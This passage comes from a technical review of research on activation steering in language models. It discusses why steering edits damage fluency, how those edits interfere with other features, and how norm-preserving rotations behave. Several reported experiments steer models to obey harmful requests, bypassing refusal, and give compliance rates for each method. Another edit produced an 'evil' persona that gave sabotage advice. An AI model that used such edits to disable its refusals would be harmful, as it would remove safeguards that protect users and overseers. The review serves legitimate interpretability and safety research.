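Their more informative finding is that weight edits show the same trade-off. They trained changes to one weight matrix, either directly or with LoRA, a lightweight fine-tuning method, and then scaled each change by a variable factor, as one would scale a steering vector. Preference rose roughly linearly before levelling off, while utility peaked near a factor of zero and then declined. So any intervention that shifts activations far enough seems to cause the damage, not just adding a vector. The hypothesis predicts this, but so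 do other explanations, including interference between concepts.

Xu and colleagues also used their analysis to design a training method, SPLIT, which minimises

$$\lambda_+ \ell_+ + \lambda_- \ell_- + \gamma \max\bigl(0,\; \theta - (\ell_- - \ell_+)\bigr)$$

where $\ell_+$ and $\ell_-$ are the negative log-probabilities of the positive and negative answers, and the other symbols are settings. The first two terms keep both answers likely, which protects utility. The last term penalises the edit until the positive answer leads by a margin $\theta$. On the ten AxBench concepts, steering vectors in Gemma had an overall score of 1.65 out of 2 with SPLIT, 1.56 with an earlier preference-based objective called RePS, and 1.06 with the mean difference. In Qwen the lead over RePS almost vanished (1.65 against 1.64). SPLIT is useful evidence that training for coherent answers gives better vectors.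 It isn't a test of the manifold, since nothing in the objective refers to distance from natural activations.

### Could a prompt produce the edited activations?

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that an edited activation almost never matches the natural activation of any prompt, so edits almost always create states the model can't reach by reading text. There are only countably many prompts, so their natural activations are a countable set of points in a continuous space, and an edit would have to land exactly on one of them.

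For a given pair of prompts, they define

$$g(\Theta) = \lVert r' - \tilde r \rVert^2$$

where $\Theta$ is the model's weights, $r'$ is the natural activation of one prompt at some token, and $\tilde r$ is the edited activation of the other. If the model's nonlinear functions are smooth enough, $g$ is real-analytic, meaning that it equals its Taylor series around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of probability zero. It is therefore enough to find one choice of weights for which $g$ isn't zero, and Mishra and colleagues construct one. The result covers mean-difference vectors as well as random ones, and it extends to models trained for a finite number of steps from ordinary random weights. Someone could choose a vector that forces a match at one token, but the activations at the next token would then almost surely differ.

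The theorem does little to explain the damage, because it applies equally to a multiplier of 0.0001, which would have no visible effect on the text. Damage should depend on how far an activation lies from natural ones, but Mishra and colleagues leave measuring that distance to future work. The proof also doesn't account for rounding in real computers, although the researchers' tests gave the same result in a heavily rounded model.

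Their experiments measured distances in three models of 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. They used an algorithm that recovers a prompt from its activations. It tries every token in the vocabulary at the first position until one reproduces the activation, then does the same at each later position. The algorithm recovered the prompt from natural activations in every model. With edited activations, it failed at the first token every time because no token produced an activation close to the edited one.

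When Mishra and colleagues took the nearest token at each position anyway, they mostly got the original prompt back, even at high multipliers. The edit had moved the activations away from the original prompt's without bringing them close to any other prompt's. Yet the edited models wrote readable answers in the paper's examples. One model, edited with a vector for an "evil" persona, gave career advice that included sabotage.

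They also looked for longer prompts that might have the same effect as an edit against refusal, by putting up to 64 examples of compliance before the request. With 32 or more examples, the unedited model often complied, but its activations were further from the edited ones than with no examples. A prompt and an edit can therefore lead to similar behaviour through different internal states.

### Straight and curved paths

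A better test would first locate the natural activations and then check whether moving away from them changes the output. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) did this for simple concepts with an obvious structure in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They asked the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" and averaged the activations at layer 28 over all questions with the same answer. The averages for the seven days lay in order around a loop. They drew a smooth curve through these averages to represent the manifold of natural activations, so they didn't rely on damage to the output to locate it.

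If the activations for the days of the week were evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, the midpoint of a straight line from Monday to Thursday would be only 0.22 from the centre, far from any day's activation. Wurgaft and colleagues replaced the model's activation with points along such straight lines, and then with points along the curve through the activations. Along the curve, probability moved from Monday to Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday in turn. Along straight lines, it jumped between values that aren't neighbours, and near the middle, unrelated words sometimes had more probability than any single answer.

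To measure how unnatural the outputs were, they fitted a second curve to the probabilities that the unedited model gives its answers. They then took the distance between an edited output $p$ and the nearest point $q$ on that curve,

$$d(p, q) = -\ln \sum_i \sqrt{p_i q_i}$$

and added it up over the path. They also ran the test in reverse. Starting from natural outputs, they searched for activations that would produce them, and checked whether these lay near the activation curve. In the table, a lower output distance is better, and a higher match means that a path lies closer to the curve.

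| Concept | Output distance, straight path | Output distance, curved path | Match of straight path | Match of path found in reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.77 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 | 0.23 | 0.78 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 | 0.24 | 0.47 |

On average, outputs on the curved path were 2.8 times closer to natural ones. The results were similar in a small network trained to predict video frames of a car in a valley. On the straight path, the predicted car blurred partway along and then jumped to its destination, while on the curved path it moved smoothly up the hill.

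This is good evidence that leaving the natural set can cause unnatural outputs, because the researchers changed only the path and kept the endpoints the same. But both endpoints are natural, so the straight path causes unnatural outputs only between them. Ordinary edits do most of their damage at high multipliers, where the activation has probably gone past any natural endpoint. The experiment also measured only the next token, not the fluency of longer text, and used only concepts with a known order. Wurgaft and colleagues haven't shown that a concept like sycophancy has a comparable curve.

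Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, worked with broader concepts and full answers. Their method, FLAS, trains a small network to output a direction of movement given the current activation, a description of the concept, and the time elapsed. The activation takes a step in that direction, the network computes a new direction from where it has landed, and so on:

$$h_{k+1} = h_k + \frac{T}{N}\, v(h_k, t_k, \text{concept})$$

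$N$ is the number of steps, usually three, and the total time $T$ serves as the multiplier. If $v$ always gave the same direction, this would be the same as adding a steering vector.

On AxBench concepts that were not in its training data, FLAS scored 1.015 overall with the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, compared with 0.762 for prompting. With the 9-billion-parameter version, the scores were 1.113 and 1.091, a gap too small to mean much. Jin and colleagues used the same strength for all concepts. In the larger model, fluency and relevance ratings stayed high at strengths where simpler edits had collapsed. In the smaller one, fluency fell to about 0.85 out of 2 at twice the usual strength, so FLAS delays the damage but doesn't prevent it.

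The learned paths were curved. In a ten-step version, the later steps pointed in similar directions to each other (cosine similarity above 0.7, where 1 means identical directions) but not to the early steps (below 0.25). The total movement also differed a lot between tokens, with an average similarity of 0.29, compared with 1 for a steering vector.

The experiment doesn't show that FLAS works because it follows the manifold. FLAS passes only the end of the path to the next layer, so whether the path was curved or straight makes no difference to later layers. With a single step, which can't curve, the smaller model still scored 0.837, above prompting. More steps probably help because they let the network compute a better endpoint. Jin and colleagues also trained FLAS to make good example answers likely, and they didn't measure distance from natural activations. A trained network may simply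 be better than a fixed vector at finding edits that leave other abilities alone, which would explain the results equally well.

### Moving edited activations back

The most direct test is to apply an ordinary edit, move the edited activations back towards natural ones, and see whether fluency returns. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, using a diffusion model, the kind of network that generates images by gradually removing noise. They trained it on a billion activations from web text, with no examples of edits, so that it learned what natural activations look like.

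The correction mixes an edited activation in equal parts with random noise, then uses the diffusion model to remove the noise in 20 small steps. The noise hides the fine detail, and the diffusion model fills in detail typical of natural activations. The edit's broad change mostly survives.

When Luo and colleagues steered a Llama model towards scientific testing methods, it repeatedly wrote "the determination of the method for". After correction, it wrote a complete sentence recommending the procedures of a "National Association of Official Testing Methods". They tested 500 directions from a sparse autoencoder in the base version of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and vectors for three character traits in the instruction-tuned version. In both cases, the correction produced more of the concept at the same fluency. Comparing at equal fluency matters because merely weakening the edit would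 also improve fluency.

Diffusion models trained with more compute also gave better results for sentiment edits in a 1-billion-parameter model. The correction helped most at edit strengths of 1 or more, where the added vector is at least as long as the average activation. This pattern fits the idea that distance from natural activations causes the damage. But a better diffusion model presumably also preserves more of the activation's content, which could explain part of the improvement.

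The correction didn't restore normal fluency at high strengths. With the "evil" vector, fluency was rated 34 out of 100 both at a multiplier of 2 without correction and at a multiplier of 3 with it, so the correction allowed a stronger edit for the same damage. The corrected text was still garbled, with punishment that "will be carried out in the manner one of fear, agony". One likely reason for the remaining damage is that the diffusion model treats each token separately, at a single layer, so it can return an activation that would be natural in some text but is wrong after "The food was".

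Two other attempts are harder to interpret. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) describes a transformer whose layers keep only the largest entries of a sparse code, so later layers can discard unusual components that an edit introduces. This model's fluency fell more slowly than a standard model's as edits got stronger, and its peak concept score was higher (about 0.23 against 0.18). But the two models differ in architecture, and the paper calls departure from the manifold only a possible cause of lost fluency. The method in *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) restores the activation's original norm and limits how far it can move along the steering vector. Text quality improved, but the method also penalises repeated tokens, which would by itself reduce repetitive loops.

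### Unfamiliar activations that do no harm

Weak edits also push activations outside the set that occurs naturally, but the text usually stays fluent. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) propose in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* that the later layers correct errors. On their account, natural activations lie in "basins", and each layer moves a displaced activation partway back towards one, as a ball rolls into a valley.

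To identify natural activations without looking at the text, researchers measured how much a block of layers lengthens natural and artificial activations in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The artificial activations hardest to distinguish from natural ones were random vectors with the same mean and covariance. Natural activations usually grew moderately, while these vectors often shrank. At the best layer of each model, growth alone ranked a randomly chosen natural activation above a randomly chosen artificial one 96.5% to 99.7% of the time.

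Luo and colleagues checked the diffusion model's output partly by Fréchet distance, which compares only means and covariances, so the artificial vectors would have passed that check almost perfectly. Evidently, an activation can match natural ones on simple statistics and the later layers can still process it differently. Luo and colleagues also had other evidence for the diffusion model's output, since replacing natural activations with corrected ones raised the language model's prediction loss by only 0.05.

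When Finlayson and colleagues inserted artificial activations into Llama, the activations' growth gradually approached the natural rate as they passed through more layers. If the layers do pull displaced activations back, that would explain why text quality stays flat for weak edits. It would also mean that damage depends on how much displacement remains near the final layers, and that distance at the edited layer predicts it poorly. Some of these experiments removed all earlier text except a start marker to isolate the feedforward layers, so they don't cover errors that spread between tokens through attention.

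An edit may work by moving an activation from one natural basin to another. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 Instruct, activations from refusals and compliant answers fell in different basins, and pushing a single token's activation into the refusal basin was enough to make the model refuse a harmless request. Some activations need a stronger push than others to reach a basin, so Finlayson and colleagues also tried choosing the strength separately for each one. When they steered from English to Chinese, this produced 19% fewer non-Chinese tokens and 4% more Chinese tokens than a fixed strength, though these counts don't measure how fluent the Chinese was.

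## Why does an edit aimed at one concept disturb others?

A language model represents far more concepts than an activation has dimensions, so the directions for those concepts overlap. Pushing an activation along one direction changes how strongly it represents other concepts. Most of these changes are tiny, but they are larger for related concepts and when the steering vector encodes more than the concept it is named for. Overlap could damage text even if the edited activation stayed close to the activation manifold. Damage from overlap and damage from leaving the manifold would both grow with edit strength, so the two are hard to separate.

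### More features than dimensions

Interpretability researchers use "feature" for a property that a model tracks, such as "this is a complaint" or "this is French". A common hypothesis is that each feature $j$ has its own direction $f_j$, a vector of length 1, and that an activation $h$ is roughly the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by its strength. A later layer can measure the strength of feature $j$ by taking the inner product $f_j \cdot h$. These measurements would be exact if all the directions were at right angles to each other, but a space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ such directions.

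In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed how a network can store more. They trained small networks to compress a list of feature strengths $x$ into fewer numbers and then recover it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad \hat{x} = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

The columns of $W$ are the feature directions, $b$ is a learned offset, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. With five features and two dimensions, the solution depended on how often the features occurred. When they were always present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and left out the other three. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five in the two dimensions, which is called superposition, and their directions pointed to the corners of a regular pentagon.

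Neighbouring spokes of the pentagon have a cosine of 0.31, and non-neighbouring spokes have a cosine of −0.81. If one feature is present with a strength of 1, its two neighbours falsely read 0.31 and the other two read −0.81. ReLU removes the negative readings, and a slightly negative offset removes the 0.31. But if both neighbours of an absent feature are present, it reads 0.62, which the same offset would not remove. The arrangement works because the features rarely occur together.

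Steering undermines that condition because it makes one feature active at every token, whatever else the text contains. It can also make that feature unusually strong. At a strength of 3, the readings for its neighbours reach 0.93, almost as if they were present.

### How much leaks into other features

After an edit, the reading of feature $j$ is

$$f_j \cdot (h + \alpha v) = f_j \cdot h + \alpha\, f_j \cdot v$$

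The last term is the interference. The squared cosine between two random directions in $d$ dimensions averages $1/d$, so the typical cosine is about $1/\sqrt{d}$ and the typical interference is about $\alpha \lVert v \rVert / \sqrt{d}$.

Suppose a model has 4,096 dimensions and 100,000 features in random directions, and an edit half as long as the activation points exactly along its target. As a fraction of the activation's norm, the target's reading rises by 0.5, while a typical other reading changes by only $0.5/\sqrt{4096} = 0.5/64 \approx 0.008$. But with so many features, about 270 readings change by more than three times that amount, about six change by more than four times, and the largest change is around 0.035. If 100 equally strong features make up the activation, each has a strength of about 0.1, so the largest change is about a third of the strength of a feature that is actually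 present.

Features also interfere with each other when nobody edits the model. A feature that is absent from the text still has a reading of about $1/64 \approx 0.016$, positive or negative, because the features that are present leak into it. That is twice the typical leak from the edit. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the edit increases this background noise by only 12%.

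Suppose a later layer treats a feature as present only if its reading exceeds 0.05. The offset and ReLU apply this kind of threshold in the toy network. The table shows how many absent features would be wrongly treated as present.

| Edit strength | Typical false reading | Absent features above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0156 | 69 |
| 0.1 | 0.0157 | 73 |
| 0.5 | 0.0175 | 210 |
| 1 | 0.0221 | 1,200 |
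| 2 | 0.0349 | 7,600 |

The threshold stops nearly all small leaks and lets large ones through, so a weak edit does almost nothing and a strong one causes thousands of errors. Braun and colleagues saw the same pattern in their summaries, where quality stayed flat and then collapsed. That pattern therefore can't show whether interference or distance from natural activations causes the damage.

Unlike this example, real transformers normalise the activation before each layer reads it, which divides every reading by the same factor. False readings stay about as large as before, but real ones shrink. At an edit strength of 2, a real feature's reading of 0.1 falls to 0.045, which is below the threshold, so the layer does not detect it.

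Real features also don't point in random directions. Related features tend to cluster, so leaks between them can be much larger than any in the table. If the directions for praise and luxury had a cosine of 0.3, the edit would raise the luxury reading by 0.15, more than the strength of a typical real feature. A steered restaurant review might then mention champagne even if the restaurant served none. The steering vector also leaks into the same features at every token, while natural interference changes from token to token.

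### Steering vectors that mix concepts

So far the steering vector has pointed exactly along one feature. A mean-difference vector points along everything that differed, on average, between the positive and negative examples. If favourable restaurant reviews contain more exclamation marks than unfavourable ones, a vector of length 1 might be

$$v = 0.9\, f_{\text{praise}} + 0.3\, f_{\text{exclamation}} + \text{smaller terms}$$

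An edit half as long as the activation then adds 0.15 to the exclamation reading, about 19 times the typical random leak. This would happen even if every feature had its own dimension. Collecting more reviews wouldn't help, because averaging removes only the random differences between examples. The reviews in each pair would need to match in their use of exclamation marks.

An edit aimed at one concept can mainly affect others. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* tests edits meant to suppress social stereotypes in pretrained and fine-tuned models. The edits suppressed stereotyped outputs in the pretrained models, but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in the fine-tuned ones. Aggregate scores did not show this difference. The paper's hypothesis is that fine-tuning makes activations vary less evenly across directions, which entangles unrelated behaviours. But the same result could also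 occur if the edit vector mixed stereotypes with something else from the start.

### Why edits of equal length have unequal effects

A leak matters only if it changes what the model writes, and some directions have far more influence on that than others. Let $p_i$ be the probability of token $i$ before the edit, $p'_i$ its probability afterwards, and $\Delta u_i$ the change in its logit. By the softmax formula,

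$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, p') = \ln \sum_i p_i e^{\Delta u_i} - \sum_i p_i \Delta u_i$$

If the changes are small, the first term is approximately the mean change plus half its variance. The mean cancels, which leaves

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, p') \approx \tfrac{1}{2} \text{Var}_p(\Delta u)$$

To second order, the KL divergence is half the variance of the logit changes, weighted by the original probabilities. (The original distribution comes first here, though the order makes no difference to second order.) An edit that raised every logit by 5 would have no effect, since the variance would be zero. If "excellent" and "terrible" each have a probability of 0.5, raising one logit by 1 gives an estimate of 0.125 nats, close to the exact value of 0.120.

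Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, express this in terms of the edit itself. Let $\delta$ be the edit, and let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives that converts a small change at the edited layer into a change in the final activation. Then

$$D_{\text{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^\top G\, \delta, \qquad G = J^\top H J$$

where $H$ is the covariance, under the current probabilities, of the vectors that turn the final activation into logits. $H$ is the Fisher information matrix of the softmax, a standard measure of how sensitive a distribution is to its parameters. $G$ carries that sensitivity back to the edited layer. Doubling an edit quadruples its estimated effect, but two edits of the same length can have very different effects if they point in different directions.

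Models are far more sensitive to changes in some directions than in others. In GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 768 dimensions, Wang and colleagues ranked directions by sensitivity and found that it fell by a factor of more than a million within the first few hundred. The effective number of sensitive directions ranged from about 18 at layer 3 to 131 at layer 11. In two 8-billion-parameter models with 4,096 dimensions, it was between 3 and 6, estimated within the 50 most sensitive directions. Edit strength, which compares only lengths, is therefore a poor guide to how much an edit will change the next token.

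The formula weights each token by its probability before the edit, so it hardly counts tokens that were very unlikely. In the restaurant example, "excellent" and "terrible" had logits of 5 and "19" had a logit of −1. If an edit raises the logit of "19" by 6, all three tokens become equally likely. The formula estimates a divergence of 0.02 nats, but the exact value is 0.40, or 1.6 with the edited distribution first. Broken text consists largely of tokens that were unlikely before the edit, so an edit could score low on this measure and still make a review incoherent.

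$G$ also covers only the next token. Attention at later tokens uses the edited activation, so a direction with no effect on the next token might still affect the one after it.

### Choosing directions with fewer side effects

Given $G$, the least disruptive edit has a simple formula. Let $q$ be the direction in which the target concept's score rises fastest, and suppose the edit must raise that score by $\rho$. Among all edits that do so, the one with the smallest estimated KL divergence is

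$$\delta^\star = \frac{\rho}{q^\top G^{\dagger} q}\, G^{\dagger} q$$

where $G^{\dagger}$ is a form of inverse that works even if some directions have no effect. Take two dimensions with sensitivities of 100 and 1, and a concept that depends equally on both, so $q = (1, 1)$. To raise the score by 1, the obvious edit is (0.5, 0.5), with an estimated divergence of 12.6. The best edit is about (0.01, 0.99), with a divergence of 0.5. It is 40% longer but changes the output 25 times less, because it does nearly all its work in the direction the output hardly notices.

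FishBack applies this idea in 30 small steps. At each step it also keeps a fixed share of movement along $q$, because progress in the ideal direction can be very slow. Wang and colleagues tested it on three changes to English verbs, from forms like "run" to forms like "runs", "running" or "ran". They used passages from web text where the forms in question already had at least 70% of the next-token probability. They then steered the model on each passage until the new form reached a set share, such as 0.7, and measured the KL divergence over all the other tokens.

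In GPT-2 Small, existing methods typically caused 1.4 to 6.5 times as much divergence as FishBack. In the 8-billion-parameter models, they caused 1.8 to 3.6 times as much at early and middle layers. Mean-difference vectors were the closest competitor in GPT-2 Small and Qwen3, and they caused less divergence than FishBack in about three cases out of ten. Replacing $G$ with a matrix that treats all directions alike increased the divergence by a median factor of 1.3 in GPT-2 Small, 1.8 in Llama 3 and 2.5 in Qwen3. This is good evidence that sensitivity matters, because the two versions were otherwise identical.

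About three quarters of the way up the larger models, the gain mostly disappeared, and only 3 of 36 comparisons were statistically significant. Sensitivity is more even across directions at these depths, so choosing the direction carefully helps less.

The comparisons include only cases where both methods reached the required share, which was often difficult. In Qwen3, FishBack succeeded in 68% to 75% of cases and mean-difference vectors in 52% to 55%. A verb ending is a much narrower target than sycophancy or a positive review, and the experiment covers only the next token. FishBack reduces unintended changes to the model's probabilities, but Wang and colleagues didn't test whether it produces more fluent text.

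Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, measure side effects by features rather than tokens. If an edit moves an activation from $h$ to $x$, the reading of a feature $f$ changes by $f \cdot (x - h)$. The average squared change over all the features except the target is

$$(x - h)^\top \Sigma\, (x - h), \qquad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}[f f^\top]$$

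COAST minimises this over $x$, given a required cosine similarity with the target direction and no change in norm. Nobody has a full list of a model's features, so COAST estimates $\Sigma$ by averaging $h h^\top$ over activations from general text. It therefore avoids directions in which ordinary activations tend to be large.

Nguyen and colleagues steered four models of 3 to 14 billion parameters to obey harmful requests, and measured accuracy on six benchmarks of 100 questions each. At the same success rate, COAST improved accuracy by up to 20% over plain addition of a vector. Slerp, which rotates the activation straight towards the target, is a more informative comparison because COAST would be identical to it if $\Sigma$ treated all directions alike. The difference between the two therefore shows how much the estimate of side effects contributes. The table gives averages over a range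 of edit strengths, with Slerp first and COAST second.

| Model | Harmful requests obeyed (%) | Accuracy (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 51.7 / 52.1 | 66.0 / 65.7 | 6.60 / 6.53 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 52.7 / 54.8 | 60.1 / 60.4 | 5.67 / 5.56 |
| Qwen 2.5, 14 billion | 7.6 / 6.9 | 71.4 / 71.4 | 2.81 / 2.80 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 19.3 / 19.5 | 71.9 / 72.2 | 2.15 / 2.15 |

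COAST and Slerp perform almost equally well, and both rotate the activation without changing its norm. Most of COAST's advantage over plain addition must come from this norm-preserving rotation.

In the Qwen model, the side-effect measure had a correlation below −0.9 with accuracy on every benchmark, and Nguyen and colleagues take this as support for the measure. But they produced the data points by varying edit strength, and almost anything that increases with strength would correlate with falling accuracy.

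COAST's near-tie with Slerp is also slight evidence against the manifold explanation, which holds that distance from natural activations is the main cause of damage. COAST avoids the directions that ordinary activations use most, so it pushes activations into directions that text seldom uses. If the manifold explanation were right, COAST should do worse than Slerp, unless its adjustments were too small to matter.

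*Angular Steering* (Vu and Nguyen, 2025) rotates activations within one fixed plane to limit interference, leaving everything at right angles to the plane unchanged. Features in superposition are only nearly at right angles to the plane, so their readings can still change. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, this method preserved Gemma 2's accuracy, but the model obeyed fewer than 10% of the harmful requests. With plain addition, it obeyed 30% to 40%, and its accuracy fell by 10% to 20%.

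### When the target and good writing share a direction

Better directions can help only if the target is separable from whatever the edit should preserve. Cai and colleagues derive the limit for small edits. Let $s_g$ be the direction in which the target score rises fastest, with a length equal to the rate of increase, and let $s_u$ be the same for a utility score such as fluency. If the edit must leave utility unchanged to first order, the greatest possible gain per unit of length is

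$$\lVert s_g \rVert\, \lvert \sin \theta \rvert$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two. At 90 degrees, protecting utility costs nothing. At 30 degrees it halves the gain, and at 10 degrees it leaves only 17%. Xu and colleagues' curves for preference and utility rest on the assumption that the angle is close to 90 degrees.

At 10 degrees, an edit must be 5.8 times as long to make up the lost gain. Cai and colleagues' bound on the error in their first-order approximation grows with the square of the edit's length, so it becomes about 33 times as large. An edit that protects fluency according to the first-order calculation could therefore still damage it.

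The same theory suggests why prompts work so well in their benchmark. If a prompt only moved one activation, the best edit of the same length, under the same utility constraint, would match or beat it to first order. But a prompt also adds tokens that every later layer can attend to. Cai and colleagues prove that if these tokens contribute enough, no edit to a single activation can match the prompt.

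They present this as a possible mechanism, not a tested explanation of their results. They don't report the angle for any real behaviour, and the proofs cover one activation in one context, whereas a steering vector acts on every token of every answer. The theory doesn't establish how often fluency and a desired behaviour conflict in practice.

### Does overlap predict side effects?

If overlap between directions causes side effects, steering with one behaviour's vector should also change other behaviours whose vectors point in a similar direction. Raj tested this with seven behaviours in four models. For each ordered pair, Raj steered with one behaviour's vector and measured the other behaviour on multiple-choice questions. Repeating this at seven depths, always with an edit strength of 0.2, gave 1,176 measurements.

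The rank correlation between the cosine similarity of two vectors and the change in the second behaviour was 0.29, and ranged from 0.21 to 0.37 across the four models. To check whether this was chance, Raj recalculated the correlation for all 5,040 ways of labelling the seven behaviours, and only the true labelling gave a value this high. Overlap between vectors therefore somewhat influences whether the second behaviour rises or falls.

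However, the overlap between the vectors didn't predict the size of the change. Ignoring signs, the correlation was 0.04, no better than chance. The average change was about 3.6 percentage points at 42% of the model's depth and between 0.6 and 1.6 points at the other depths, so the depth of the edit seems to matter more than the overlap.

This counts against the simplest version of the interference explanation, in which the leak is proportional to the cosine. But the calculation describes readings at the edited layer, while Raj measured answers after the later layers had transformed the edited activations. Thresholds would remove some leaks, and differences in sensitivity would magnify others. Many of the changes were also so small that noise could hide a relationship, and each vector probably mixes several features. The results are compatible with interference, but they show that cosine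 similarity alone is not enough to predict an edit's side effects.

Raj also tested whether general disturbance could account for the edits' intended effects. For each of 109 edits, Raj generated random directions and scaled them until they caused the same KL divergence as the edit on prompts about other behaviours. The real vectors changed their target behaviour by 12.4 points on average, and the random ones by almost nothing. Random directions raise the behaviour about as often as they lower it, so their average would be close to zero even if individual ones had sizeable effects. Still, the real vectors' large average effect must come from their particular directions, because random directions that caused equal disturbance didn't reproduce it.

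### Sparse neurons and a crowded stream

Recent work has questioned how much features overlap, but mostly in a different part of the model. A neuron is one of the numbers that the feedforward part computes internally before it adds its result to the residual stream. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a model's computations can be described about as sparsely using neurons as using the features of sparse autoencoders. This challenges the usual view that each neuron responds to several unrelated concepts.

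Even with this finding, interference remains in the residual stream, where steering vectors usually act. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, or about 459,000 in total, and all of them write to a stream with 4,096 dimensions. That is 112 neurons for each dimension, so their output directions would have to overlap even if every neuron had exactly one function. Editing a single-function neuron instead of the stream might isolate a concept better, which would help with steering vectors that mix concepts, but the neuron's output would still overlap with others in the stream.

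Dan Balsam, chief technology officer of the interpretability company Goodfire, draws a similar distinction in The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*. Balsam thinks the feedforward layers are already fairly sparse and tractable, but expects researchers to need a different tool for the residual stream that looks for small groups of dimensions instead of single directions.

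## What does an edit do to the size of an activation?

Adding a steering vector turns an activation towards a concept and usually increases its norm, or length. Several researchers suspected that the change in norm caused much of the damage to text, so they designed edits that rotate the activation without changing its norm. Rotation has some advantages, but the most careful comparison found that keeping the norm fixed made almost no difference to weak edits and made strong ones worse.

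### The norm after an edit

Let $h$ be an activation with norm $r$, and let $s$ be a steering vector scaled to a length of 1, so that the edit adds a vector of length $\alpha$. If $c$ is the cosine between $h$ and $s$, the new norm is

$$\lVert h + \alpha s \rVert = \sqrt{r^2 + 2\alpha r c + \alpha^2}$$

The next layer normalises this activation before using it. Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 do so with RMSNorm, a simpler form of layer normalisation that divides the activation by the root mean square of its numbers without subtracting the mean. As Vu and Nguyen point out, every activation then has the same length (before the learned scale). If the edit has made the activation longer, normalisation shrinks everything in it, including the original content, which reaches the next layer at this fraction of its usual strength:

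$$\frac{r}{\sqrt{r^2 + 2\alpha r c + \alpha^2}}$$

The table gives values for a steering vector at right angles to the activation ($c = 0$).

| Edit strength ($\alpha / r$) | New norm divided by old | Original content in the next layer's input | Angle turned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.005 | 0.995 | 6° |
| 0.5 | 1.12 | 0.89 | 27° |
| 1 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 45° |
| 3 | 3.16 | 0.32 | 72° |

Suppose the activation at "was" in "The food was" encodes that the text is a restaurant review and that an adjective should come next. At an edit strength of 3, the next layer gets that information at a third of its usual strength, and the praise direction makes up 95% of the length of that layer's input.

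The change in norm also depends on the cosine. If the activation points partly away from the concept, with $c = -0.5$, an edit strength of 1 leaves the norm unchanged, and an edit strength of 0.5 reduces it by 13%. The same steering vector can therefore lengthen one token's activation and shorten another's.

Restoring the original norm would not bring back the lost content, because the loss comes from the change of direction. Suppose the edit has strength 1 and we then shrink the activation back to length $r$. The next layer normalises the activation anyway, so its input is the same with or without the correction, and the original content is still at 0.71. The norm still matters because later layers add their outputs to the activation itself, not to the normalised copy.

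### Why one coefficient means different things at different layers

Norms grow with depth because each layer adds something to the residual stream. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) calculates that if $L$ layers each add an independent random vector of length 1, the norm is about $\sqrt{L}$, or 8 after 64 layers, because the squared lengths add up. Growth is faster if the layers' outputs point in similar directions. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) notes that growth can be roughly linear early in training, and reports norms in standard models up to 120 times those in a design that prevents this buildup. Vu and Nguyen describe the growth in the models they studied as exponential. Some newer designs try to limit the growth. One, listed in *LayerRoPE* (2026), multiplies each layer's normalised input by a factor that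 falls with depth.

An added vector of length 10 turns an activation of norm 10 by 45 degrees (with $c = 0$), but an activation of norm 100 by only 6 degrees. So a coefficient that ruins text at an early layer could do almost nothing at a late one. Coefficients don't carry over between models either. *A Coin Flip Per Token* used steering vectors of length 1 and raised the coefficient until text quality was about to drop sharply. The resulting coefficients were 2 to 2.5 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and 30 to 35 for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2.

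Norms also differ between tokens at the same layer. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, measured this variation three quarters of the way through the layers of seven models. Among generated tokens, the standard deviation of the norm was 11% to 16% of the mean in the instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models, 21% in Gemma 2, and 90% in the base version of Llama 3.1. Among all the tokens of a prompt, it was between 100% and 479%. In Llama and Qwen, much of this variation comes from the first token, whose norm can be far larger than any other's. Adding a fixed steering vector would barely change the direction of that token's activation, even if it changed the direction of the others substantially.

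### Rotating instead of adding

Vu and Nguyen proposed rotation partly to avoid tuning coefficients. Adding a steering vector at every layer requires tuning a separate coefficient for each layer, and these coefficients have no upper limit. Their method needs only a single angle between 0 and 360 degrees. They also show that adding a steering vector and then restoring the activation's norm rotates the activation by less than 180 degrees in the plane that contains both vectors.

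Their own method rotates activations within a fixed plane. One axis is the steering vector, which in their main tests is a direction for refusal, and the other is the main way that direction varies from layer to layer. They rotate the normalised copy of the stream that goes into each attention and feedforward block, so the edit never directly changes the norm of the stream itself.

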